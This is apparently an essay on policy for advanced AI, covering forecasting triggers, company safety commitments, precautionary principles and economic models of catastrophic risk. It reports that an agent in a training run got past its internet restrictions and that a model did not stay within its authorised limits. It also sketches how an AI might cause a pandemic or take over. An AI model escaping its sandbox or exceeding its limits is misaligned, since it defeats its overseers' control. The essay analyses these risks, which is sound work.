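*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, contains one of the best-known proposals for a trigger. It proposes that planners reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI systems can complete several-week software projects without help, or once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it.

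A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, five times the longest horizon that METR can measure. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI systems would get from 16 hours to 80 in a little over nine months, and METR's present tasks couldn't confirm that they had. A government that treated 80 hours as the dangerous level and needed 24 months to respond should have started when the horizon reached 75 minutes, which OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed by August 2025. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the starting point would have been about seven and a half hours, which AI systems passed by February 2026. Anyone who would act at 80 hours should therefore already be preparing. These calculations don't show that 80 hours is dangerous, and completing half of a set of tidy test tasks is easier than finishing real projects reliably.

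The trigger for automated research has a different problem, because whether it has been met depends on the measure used. Anthropic's figure for code written by AI, over 80 per cent, would have met it by May 2026, but the company's August rating of 26 per cent for research led by AI would not. Sarma and colleagues want the AI companies to agree on a standard measure, since only they can directly observe how much of their research is automated. But each company has reasons not to publish the figure, which could help competitors or attract regulators.

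Benchmarks also become less informative over time. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. Some high scores may also reflect memorised answers. In one experiment GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

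*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes four criteria for indicators: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Time horizons are relevant but have become hard to observe. Spending on computing power is easier to observe, and Sarma and colleagues rate it as one of the more robust signals, but more computing power doesn't guarantee more capable AI. Forecasts of a particular year make poor indicators. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, so a trigger tied to that date could have fired without any change in AI capabilities.

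A government needs several imperfect indicators and should match them to the decision it is making. For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend responding to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. For workers, they recommend building the means to respond in advance, then responding to job losses and changes in wages.

They also warn against letting any indicator trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and many supposedly difficult tests, and no single milestone changed policy very much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response may depend on things nobody foresaw. These are strong reasons not to shut down data centres automatically because of one test score, but much weaker reasons not to automate temporary payments to people who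 have lost their jobs. A mistaken payment costs money for a few months, whereas delaying payments to debate the figures could leave people without an income.

### What happened to the companies' promises

AI companies have also been using triggers. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to add safeguards or stop if its models reach a certain level of danger. Two of these commitments came under pressure in 2026.

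In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. But the original pledge had to hold under competitive pressure, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone else's consent.

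OpenAI's threshold held up better. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its safety framework. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a more limited version two days later. Seven months before the announcement, OpenAI had for the first time treated a model as having reached "High", the level below. A government that needed a year to prepare for Critical would have been too late if it had started preparing then.

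OpenAI stopped some of its work later that month, but only after incidents had occurred. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). So companies can stop quickly and at considerable cost, but it is less clear that they will do so before something goes wrong.

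On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Laws can be delayed too. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, but it had to pass an amendment in public to do so, which is harder than revising a company policy. A trigger is more likely to be followed if someone outside the company checks the indicator and the response goes ahead unless a legislature votes to stop it.

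### What a government could prepare now

**Automatic income support.** The emergency payments that RAND recommends would start once job losses crossed a threshold. Officials would track those losses with real-time labour-market data. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar rule for recessions, triggered when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low for the past year.

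Suppose unemployment rises steadily from 4 to 12 per cent over three years, roughly the increase in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Sahm's rule would be triggered after a little over three months, with unemployment at about 4.7 per cent. Unemployment would be about 5 per cent if payments started a month after the trigger, but about 10 per cent if the government needed 24 months after the trigger to pass a law and build a payment system.

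The Sahm rule also triggered in the summer of 2024, while the American economy was still growing. A false alarm like that is affordable if the payments stop when the indicator recovers. A bigger worry is that the rule won't trigger when it should, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The law should therefore also use a second indicator, such as the share of adults with a job, adjusted for ageing.

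The support may matter most during recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If so, years of stable employment figures would be weak evidence that workers are safe from automation. The article also recommends better payment systems, which would be useful in almost any future, including one in which AI stalls and the next emergency is a flood.

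**Public wealth funds.** A government can't create a large fund in an emergency, because the fund needs decades to grow. Suppose a government pays in 1 per cent of GDP every year and the investments grow as fast as the economy. After 20 years the fund is worth 20 per cent of GDP. If the fund then pays out 4 per cent of its value each year, citizens receive 0.8 per cent of GDP, less than a tenth of the transfer that cognitive workers would need in the extreme scenario. A fund started now would therefore supplement taxes. If the government waited until after a sudden break, it would have to buy shares at whatever price they had reached.

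AI Frontiers reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want governments to start experimenting now with giving citizens capital. A fund that holds shares in thousands of companies around the world is a reasonable investment whether or not AI transforms the economy, but one that holds mainly AI companies would lose most of its value if AI disappoints.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Most of Britain's emergency powers under the Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, so Parliament had to decide whether they were still needed. A sunset clause can also end a useful programme, as it did with America's wage-insurance scheme, and a legislature dealing with several crises at once is even more likely to miss a renewal. Emergency powers over people should therefore have sunset clauses, but support for people who have lost their incomes should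 continue unless the legislature changes it at a scheduled review.

A trigger based on a dangerous capability needs independent evaluation, because it is unreliable if the government has to ask the developer whether a model has reached it. Sarma and colleagues report that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers publish. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them weren't told this.

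Britain and the United States already have public bodies that test AI systems, and both could expand them. Their staff would be useful if AI advanced quickly, if it stalled, or if a quite different technology replaced today's models. Sarma and colleagues also count technical expertise, the tracking of AI capabilities and international forums as useful across scenarios. They admit that much of this might not be ready on the shortest timelines, which is a reason for governments to start with what they can do in months.

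Other measures are bets on a particular future. Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which subsidises the wages of workers on reduced hours, helped the country avoid rising unemployment after 2008. It works best when the lost work comes back. If machines have taken over the work permanently, it could keep people in those jobs for years. Starting a full basic income now is a bet on extreme change, and imposing strict safety rules now is a bet that dangerous systems are close. Sarma and colleagues note that waiting to see what happens to workers also assumes a particular timeline, one in which change is slow. A government may have good reasons to make some of these bets, but it should write down what each one assumes and which evidence would change its mind.

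## When does the risk of catastrophe justify precaution?

An adaptive plan relies on being able to correct mistakes. A government can close a failed job programme, but nobody could revise a plan after an AI system had killed everyone or taken permanent control. People who worry about such outcomes often appeal to precaution, which means acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen.

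### What "better safe than sorry" might require

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when "serious or irreversible damage" threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak commitment, because a government can still decline to act if it decides a measure costs too much.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They called for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, other writers turn precaution into a decision rule, often maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

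These versions would lead to quite different AI policies. Under the Rio wording, a minister couldn't reject safety tests just because nobody has proved that a model is dangerous. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to show that the model was safe, and the effect of the rule would depend on the standard of proof. Requiring proof that a system will never do serious harm would amount to a ban, because no developer can provide it. If the model only had to pass certain tests, the rule would work like a licence. Under maximin, the government would compare only the worst result of allowing the model with the worst result of forbidding it.

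### When the precaution is dangerous too

In *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) objects that strong versions of precaution rule out every option. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and patients may die if a regulator withholds a drug they need until its safety is certain. A rule against anything that might do serious harm would therefore forbid the ban and the delay as well as the drug. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

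He proposes a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Regulators should identify the worst scenarios and try to eliminate the worst of them, while considering the cost of the precaution and any new catastrophe it might cause.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), describes the critics' case as a dilemma. They argue that weak versions of the principle are trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves, since a precaution they require may also be harmful enough for them to forbid. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction, because the evidence that a precaution is harmful may also meet the minimum.

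Steel's solution is proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency, according to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it doesn't also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of the consistent precautions.

Suppose a government adopts a rule forbidding anything that could plausibly lead to permanent catastrophe, and uses the rule to justify a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Enforcing the ban might require an authority that controls every large data centre on Earth, and that authority could become a global tyranny. If that is plausible, the rule forbids the ban too, so the ban fails Steel's consistency test. The government could demand stronger evidence of both dangers, or choose a milder precaution, such as holding back one model for three months of testing. The test can't settle which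 dangers are plausible, but it requires a government to judge the technology and the restriction by the same standard.

### Looking only at the worst case

Since maximin can give up large gains to avoid a slightly worse outcome, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), would use it only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
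2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. Advanced AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, and researchers disagree about the fourth. But it probably fails the second, because many people care a great deal about the possible gains. They care especially about cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them, and forgoing AI doesn't guarantee them an acceptable minimum.

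Steel points out that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy, so several other rules would give the same answer. The conditions therefore give little guidance about which rule to follow when one of them fails.

Even cautious rules can conflict. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. If the treatment works, treating the lake gives −5 and doing nothing gives −12. If the lake would recover anyway, the results are −5 and 0. If the lake is doomed, they are −17 and −12. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for the treatment. Minimax regret favours the treatment, because it falls short of the better option by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7.

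Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Suppose an action gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 90 − 50, or +40. A cautious person might square the probability of the good outcome, which reduces its weight from 0.9 to 0.81 and leaves 0.19 for the loss. The action is then worth 81 − 95, or −14, so she would decline. She would accept if the gain were above about 117, whereas someone following maximin would refuse no matter how large the gain was.

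Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. But she argues that policymakers choosing for people whose attitudes they don't know, such as future generations, should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The choice of attitude matters most for a gamble that nobody can repeat, because good and bad luck can't even out. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that this kind of caution is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. On her view, a government with a good estimate of the risk from AI could still have reason to be more careful than maximizing expected value would require.

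### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman derived an extreme case for precaution from expected value alone. His dismal theorem concerns the value of an extra pound to people in a ruined future. If η in the Ramsey rule is 2, that value quadruples each time their consumption halves. The pound's expected value today depends on whether worse levels of ruin become improbable fast enough to offset this increase.

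Under a bell curve, the probability of extreme losses falls fast enough to keep the expected value of an extra pound left for the future finite. Under a fat-tailed distribution, extreme losses are still rare, but their probability falls more slowly. Suppose the chance that consumption halves n times is proportional to 1/n³, and that each halving makes an extra pound worth four times as much. Eleven halvings are then about 75 per cent as likely as ten, but add about three times as much to the expected value because the pound is worth four times as much. Each further halving adds even more, so the total has no limit. On this calculation, people today should give up almost everything they have to leave slightly more for that future.

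The theorem needs two main assumptions. The first is the fat tail, which Weitzman thought followed from limited evidence, because a planner who estimates the range of possible outcomes from a few observations can't rule out a very wide one. The second is that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman avoided concluding that society should spend everything on the climate by setting a floor under consumption, which gave a finite answer. But the answer was very sensitive to where he put the floor, so he advised against trusting precise cost-benefit figures for catastrophes.

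William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* that the result holds only under special conditions, including strong risk aversion, a very fat tail, and a society that can't learn and act in time. If ruin were infinitely bad, as the assumption about near-zero consumption implies, people should spend without limit to prevent even the tiniest risk of it, such as one from an asteroid. But people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits.

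Nordhaus's point about learning is weaker for AI than for the climate. Governments can watch temperatures for decades and cut emissions further if warming is worse than expected, but a fast intelligence explosion might leave them only months to respond. His objection to infinite losses still applies. Extinction would destroy everything people value about the future, a loss that is enormous but finite in most economic models. The dismal theorem therefore doesn't show that every risk of extinction is intolerable.

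### What a delay is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but can't restore the valley after building. If the developer may later learn more about the valley's value, leaving it alone has extra value because it keeps the choice open. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

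Suppose an irreversible action gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.1. A delay costs 5.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now | −10 |
| Decline for good | 0 |
| Delay, and learn the truth | 85 |
| Delay, with a test that catches half of the dangerous cases | 35 |
| Delay, and learn nothing | −5 |

A delay that reveals whether the action is safe is worth 90 − 5 = 85, because the decision-maker then acts only if it is safe. A delay that provides no information is worse than declining at once. Even a poor test can justify the delay. If it never fails a safe action, it only needs to catch more than 15 per cent of the dangerous ones.

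But the decision-maker also has to stay in control during the delay. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a less careful rival takes the same action in that time, and that the rival's action has a 30 per cent chance of causing the loss instead of 10. The delay is then worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 230 − 5, or −11, slightly worse than acting now. AI companies use this argument to justify hurrying. It depends on how reckless the rival is and how likely it is to act first, and each company has an interest in overestimating both.

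Trying an action is often the best way to learn about it, which is a problem if the first failure is permanent. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because machine abilities would grow much faster than human ones. They conclude that researchers would have to make sure beforehand that the system's goals were compatible with human welfare. Researchers would therefore have to learn from weaker systems, or from tests of the dangerous system under tight control, since waiting alone would teach them nothing about a machine that nobody has built.

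### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simple model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year it is used. He says the risk figures are made up.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. This is about six times the average person's yearly consumption. If another year of AI carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is therefore worth 6 per cent of consumption. That year also raises consumption by 10 per cent, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption,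 because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is already 12 per cent of consumption, so they should never start.

The stopping point depends heavily on η, which Jones calls γ. If η is 1, people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. When η is above 1, the satisfaction that consumption can bring has a ceiling, so further growth soon adds little to offset the risk of death.

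In a fuller version, society faces the whole risk at once and decides whether to use AI at all. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If η is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. This is the dismal theorem in reverse, because an unlimited gain, rather than an unlimited loss, outweighs everything else. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and thinks values above 1 are more reasonable. If η is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction.

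Longer lives make a much bigger difference. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a considerable risk of dying now. Giving more weight to the future doesn't necessarily lower the acceptable risk either, because future generations would also live longer. With very little discounting, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent.

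These thresholds assume a choice between risky AI and no AI. If a safer, narrower system could deliver most of the medical benefits, the extra years of life would be a weak reason to accept the risks of a more general one. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though many would find extinction worse because nobody would be left to carry on.

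Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of disaster justifies large spending on AI safety. In their model, society would still pay a lot for safety under assumptions that favour taking the gamble. A rough calculation with Jones's figures supports their finding. If people value a life at about $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, or two and a half years of average American consumption.

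### The people who die while others wait

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent many of these deaths, we must count them when deciding whether to delay it. He compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a patient with a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette.

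Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everybody exceeds 97 per cent. This threshold would be lower if the medical gains were smaller, falling to 33 per cent if a successful launch added only 20 years.

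A launch can also wait for safety research. Bostrom's basic timing formula implies that people should launch when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
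| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if research hardly helps, and it soon becomes unnecessary if research helps very quickly. The longest waits come in between.

Accepting a 19 per cent chance of extinction follows partly from counting only people alive today. A planner who cared instead about whether humanity survives would compare the fall in AI risk from waiting with the risk of extinction from other causes, not with ordinary deaths. If those other causes add up to 0.1 per cent a year and research cuts AI risk by 10 per cent of its current level each year, the planner should wait until AI risk is below about 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes about 38 years, compared with nine if only people alive today count. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about whose lives count, which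 better forecasts wouldn't settle.

Bostrom says he leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also care about their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. The reply was that although concern for one's children favours waiting, concern for one's elderly parents favours hurrying. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

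In many of the scenarios in Bostrom's more detailed models, the best pause comes late, once a dangerous system exists but before its general release, and lasts from a few months to a few years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At that stage researchers can examine the system itself, rather than only its predecessors, and use it to help with safety research. He expects this work to progress very fast for weeks or months, then more slowly for perhaps a year.

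The advice to hurry at first is less convincing than the advice to pause later, because it assumes that the people who hurry will later be willing and able to stop. After years of racing, they may have investors to repay and rivals close behind. Hurrying would also give governments less time to build the testing bodies that make a pause useful.

### The calls to slow down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster from superintelligence as almost certain, want governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. AI companies discussed much milder proposals in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the Indian news agency ANI, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry,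 and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to be paced and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

The value-of-waiting example shows why Amodei's proposal needs both evaluators and coordination. Evaluators improve the test, and coordination reduces the chance that a rival acts during the delay. But the two companies committed only to the evaluators, who could find a serious danger and still be unable to prevent a release if every company feared losing its position.

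A leading company can pause on its own, and Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Leads are only a few months, however, so the pause would be short. A government can impose a longer one, but an exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects. An international ban could reduce that danger, though the parties might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. As a limited alternative, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

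He also warns that a pause may come too early and discredit later ones. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances even faster when it ends. These risks are reasons to be careful about when and how to pause, but they don't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He gives no probabilities for them, and an agreement that also covered chips and algorithms could avoid some of them.

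### Can society recover?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main policy for catastrophic risks. Resilience means preparing before a harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

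In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. This policy worked because the market survived the crash and could benefit from the new curbs. Resilience is also useful against several dangers at once. For example, spare hospital capacity helps in a pandemic whether or not AI helped to cause it.

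Whether this is enough depends on what kind of loss is possible. If better preparation cut the loss in the earlier example from 1,000 to 500, acting now would be worth +40 instead of −10, even without any restriction. But if the loss is extinction, plans for recovery can't reduce it, so only lowering its probability helps. Cutting the probability from 10 to 5 per cent would raise the value of acting now to 95 − 50, or +45.

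Some resilience measures do lower that probability. An AI system that wanted to cause a pandemic might have to break into a laboratory's network, obtain genetic material and spread the virus before health authorities noticed. If a separate defence at each of these three steps stopped half of the attempts that reached it, one attempt in eight would succeed. This assumes that the defences fail independently, but an intelligent attacker would look for a weakness they share or a route that avoids them all. Defences built for human criminals may therefore give much less protection against a system that is better than people at finding such routes.

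Resilience can also fail without a sudden disaster. Citizens who gradually lost influence over the state might still have hospitals, courts and elections but no longer have the power to repair them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these dangers are unlikely because organisations will adopt AI slowly and keep control of it. They may be right, but they say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. The case for precaution rests on outcomes much worse than the median. A planner can agree with them about the most likely future and still want protection against a one-in-twenty chance that they are wrong.

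For harms from which society can recover, such as fraud, job losses and most accidents, building resilience is usually better than imposing restrictions, which would also delay the benefits. Stronger precautions make sense before a step that nobody could undo, such as releasing a system that can copy itself beyond its developer's control. Even these precautions don't have to be drastic. A government could require outside tests before that step and delay it if the system fails.

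Such a pause needs a way to end. Bostrom warns against endless postponement, which he compares to a swimmer repeatedly putting off getting into cold water. A law that authorises a pause could name the test results that would end it and require a new vote to extend it past a fixed date. If the tests still couldn't tell a safe system from a dangerous one by then, the legislature would have to decide whether another year was likely to improve them.

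## Can anyone plan for outcomes that nobody can describe?

Planners need a list of futures to make a robust choice, an indicator to set a trigger, and a danger to guard against when they take a precaution. Each requires describing what might happen. If Vinge was right that people will have to discard their old models at a singularity, today's descriptions may be useless, including descriptions of disaster.

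### A wall or a fog?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen wrote comments, Vinge replied, and the argument continued for two weeks on an email list, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, found three claims in the word "singularity": that progress becomes extremely fast, that machines become more intelligent than people, and that nobody can predict what happens afterwards. The third doesn't follow from the other two. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have reason to steer towards a good one. Vinge's own advice, that people should try to set the initial conditions, therefore assumes that some effects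 are predictable.

Another participant, Anders Sandberg, had warned that people who call the post-singularity world unpredictable often end all inquiry, much as some believers do by appealing to the will of God. He thought this also made people feel helpless. In *The Singularity*, the writer Stewart Brand (1999) noticed that when people treat the coming decades as unknowable, they start to glorify speed, and behaviour they would once have called reckless looks decisive. Both helplessness and haste are bad for planning, but neither is evidence about whether the future is predictable.

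Hanson disputed the comparison behind Vinge's claim, that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all. Because people can think abstractly, they can grasp most things that someone explains in enough detail, and groups can manage systems too complicated for any one member. He expected the future to grow less certain the further ahead people look, as it always has, rather than become unknowable past some point.

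In his reply, Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition was still that the strong claim was true, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, while the rest supplied extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", but later that month complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

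Hanson's objection is a good reply to the goldfish analogy, but it doesn't solve the planner's problem, because understanding an explanation is much easier than making a prediction. For example, an intelligent Roman could have understood how a central bank works if someone had explained it, but no Roman official could have predicted central banks and planned for them.

Prediction may not require understanding, however. Hal Finney pointed out in a post to the email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) that butterflies understand nothing about people but still avoid them, as they avoid other large animals. Lice and cockroaches do even better, since they live off people. People might likewise predict the few aspects of superhuman behaviour that matter most to them. But insects inherited their instincts from ancestors that survived, and people would meet superhuman minds without having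 evolved such instincts. The examples also leave out the species whose instincts were wrong.

Vinge went on planning despite the wall he had described. He divided the possibilities into no singularity, a sudden one and a gradual one, and suggested symptoms to watch for. If engineers kept specifying exactly how large systems should behave, he expected the systems to become too complex to specify and progress to stall. If the most powerful systems instead came to resemble living things, hard to predict in detail but good at their jobs, he thought a singularity was more likely. Today's AI systems fit the second description fairly well, because developers train them on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so his prediction about the approach to a singularity was useful.

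### What might still be true afterwards

The laws of physics are the safest thing to assume will still hold after a singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another participant in the 1998 exchange, gave the example of faster-than-light communication, which no AI is likely to achieve, however clever. He also mentioned a computing problem that mathematicians have proved no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently.

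A planner can learn more from physical limits like these than one might expect. People use about 20 trillion watts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled every three years, it would reach that level in less than 40 years, and waste heat would make the surface too hot to live on before then. An economy on Earth that doubled every three years would therefore have to slow down, use less and less energy per unit of output, or move much of its industry into space. Land and energy would probably stay scarce, so a tax on them could still raise revenue if there were still a state able to collect it, which physical limits don't ensure.

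Competition is a less reliable guide. Bostrom thought that if several independent agents competed after a singularity, ordinary economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. For example, agents that spent everything would tend to lose out to agents that invested. But he also suspected that there might be only one dominant agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity, doubted in the same exchange that there would be conflicting goals or limited resources for game theory to work on. Even if competition continued, it would only help to predict which agents survived, not how they would treat people.

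Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that values would persist. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values. It will then have enormous power to shape the world to fit them, and he saw no reason for it to change its most basic values. The future should therefore follow one of a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to the world that some set of values recommends. On this view, a planner who can't describe life in 2100 might still affect which track the world takes.

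The argument's weak point is its assumption that the builders get the values right. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake, and OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. Vinge gave a reason to doubt the rest of the argument. He thought a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had grown enough. Even a planner who knew the values might not be able to work out what world would satisfy them.

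Lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to reverse, gives planners a reason to act early because the effects last. Suppose a new constitution has a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year. It would last 20 years on average, so making a good constitution 1 percentage point more likely would add an expected 0.2 years of good government. If machines enforced the constitution and the yearly chance of collapse fell to 0.1 per cent, it would last 1,000 years on average and the expected gain would be 10 years. But if the planner was wrong about which constitution was good, the loss would also be 50 times as large.

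### Changing the odds after a discovery

Decision theorists have tried to work out how a reasonable person should respond to discovering an outcome she had never thought of. Normally, learning removes possibilities. A detective who clears one of three suspects divides that suspect's probability between the other two in proportion to what they already had. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) considers the opposite case, in which learning adds a possibility. The new outcome takes probability from each of the old ones in proportion to what they had, so the odds between them stay the same. If two outcomes had probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and the new one gets 25 per cent, the old ones fall to 45 and 30 per cent, and the first is still one and a half times as likely as the second.

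Karni and Vierø derive this from assumptions about a person's choices. One is that her ranking of gambles with known odds doesn't change when she becomes aware of new options. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the 25 per cent has to come from outside the theory.

To protect people's incomes, a hypothetical ministry must choose between a tax on company profits and a public fund that owns shares around the world. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that most people will keep their jobs and a 40 per cent chance that machines owned by domestic companies will replace most workers. Then an official realises that foreign companies might own the machines. The scores below are invented.

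| Future | Chance before | Chance after | Profit tax | Share fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people keep their jobs | 60% | 45% | 60 | 55 |
| Machines owned at home replace them | 40% | 30% | 80 | 60 |
| Machines owned abroad replace them | – | 25% | 10 | 60 |

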